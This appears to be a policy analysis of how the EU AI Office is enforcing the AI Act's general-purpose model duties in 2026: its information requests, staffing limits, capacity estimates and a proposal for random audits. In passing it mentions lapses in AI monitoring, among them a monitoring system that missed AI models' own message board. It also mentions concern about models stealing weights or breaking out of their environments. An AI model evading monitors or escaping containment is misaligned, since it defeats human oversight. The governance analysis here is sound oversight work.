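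Anthropic reported some lapses of its own in October 2024, including a set of evaluations it finished three days late. A company that reports such a trivial delay is probably checking its own conduct with some care. A simple count of known lapses would therefore put companies that look for them at a disadvantage.

The incidents of 2026 are more serious evidence. OpenAI overlooked its models' message board despite having a framework, a board committee and a monitoring system. The outside test of Anthropic's monitoring, by contrast, led to repairs.

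There is hardly any public evidence that a governance measure has reduced harm. The best candidates are decisions to wait, such as OpenAI's two-week pause in training after the Hugging Face intrusion or Anthropic's delays of November 2026. They show that management can slow down, but to show that this prevented harm, a company would have to disclose what it found and fixed in the meantime. Companies have no incentive to publish their near-disasters. An embedded evaluator could help by recording which release decisions changed because of an internal objection.

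### What the AI Office has asked for

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models in the EU, writes that the Office had been very cooperative until then. It now expected providers to have worked out whether their models carry systemic risk, drafted their documentation, appointed a representative and either signed the Code or complied in another way. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions on Article 55.

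Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, described the contents two days later in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know:

- how companies protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model;
- how much access they give outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
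- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

Virkkunen did not name the recipients. Some of the most advanced developers received requests, but not all, because the Commission was already in close contact with several. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether they had heard from the Commission.

More than 30 companies received questions on copyright. They had either failed to publish the required summary of their training data or ignored informal questions. This is the clearest evidence of non-compliance in the first year, and anyone can visit a website to check whether a company has published its summary. Compliance with the systemic-risk duties is harder to check, so a low number of known breaches is weak evidence that providers are meeting them.

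In October, Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that the requests had gone to providers around the world. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, a concern that goes beyond theft.

The public accounts of the August requests mention security, outside evaluators and monitoring, but not risk committees, internal audit or whistleblower policies. The Office may have judged these less urgent or expected to find them in the Frameworks it already had. If it keeps leaving them out, providers will reasonably conclude that Commitment 8 matters less than the other commitments.

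Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported on 12 October that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic separate questions about their incidents, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) already described these as an investigation. In December, however, a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information", as Stanciuc reports. Neither the replies nor any changes the providers made as a result are public.

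### A small office with large powers

The most common criticism is that the AI Office has too few people for this work. Stan put the evaluation unit at 36 people in July. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites a New York Times figure of about 40 for the AI safety unit in September. If both figures describe the same unit, it had not grown much. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the Commission president's party, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. In an open letter, eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked for 160 staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

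AI Founders concludes that enforcement will be selective and driven by complaints. The record so far partly supports this. The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic followed incidents in the news, but the Office approached more than 30 companies about copyright without waiting for an incident at each one.

A rough calculation suggests that the staff shortage limits independent testing more than the reading of Model Reports. Suppose 12 providers release three models a year each, and 40 staff can spend half their working time examining them. At 44 working weeks a year, that is 880 person-weeks. If three people need four weeks to read a Model Report properly, all 36 reports take 432 person-weeks. If an independent test of a model takes eight people eight weeks, the remaining time is enough for seven tests. With 160 staff on the same terms, the Office could test all 36 models.

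The Office can probably read everything but test only a fifth of it. Its capacity is better than the criticism suggests for reviewing paperwork, but worse for checking the most important claims. In a second open letter, The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others argue that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. According to Uuk's summary, they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, for example on computing power and evaluation results.

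The members of the Scientific Panel serve two-year terms and advise the Office on matters including evaluation methods, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They advise rather than inspect, though the Commission can also appoint independent experts for an evaluation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* that two other EU bodies, the cybersecurity agency ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre, are testing Chinese open-weight models alongside American and European ones. Such testing is particularly useful for models whose developers haven't signed anything, because a tester who can download the weights doesn't need the developer's cooperation.

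For closed models, lack of access can be a bigger obstacle than lack of staff. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports a three-month wait. At the current pace of releases, a model may be close to replacement by then. A formal demand for access, backed by a fine, might have shortened that wait, but more evaluators would not have.

Requests for information suit a small office because one official can draft a question that takes a company's lawyers and engineers weeks to answer. A company that supplies incorrect or misleading information risks a fine. According to Euractiv, a company that does not reply gets another request, and can be fined if it ignores that one too. In the autumn, the Office used such requests to obtain replies from OpenAI and Anthropic after finding their voluntary documents insufficient.

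But a provider's answer to a request is still a declaration. If the AI Office asks whether a risk committee reviews each release, the provider will say yes. The Office would learn more by choosing one release and asking for the dated test results, the committee's papers and the decision. Providers find these records much harder to alter, especially if an embedded evaluator or a whistleblower has seen the originals.

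Random selection would let the same staff oversee more models. If the Office tested seven of 36 releases a year, chosen at random, a provider with three releases would have about an even chance of at least one test. Because it would not know which model to prepare, it would have to keep its records in order for all three.
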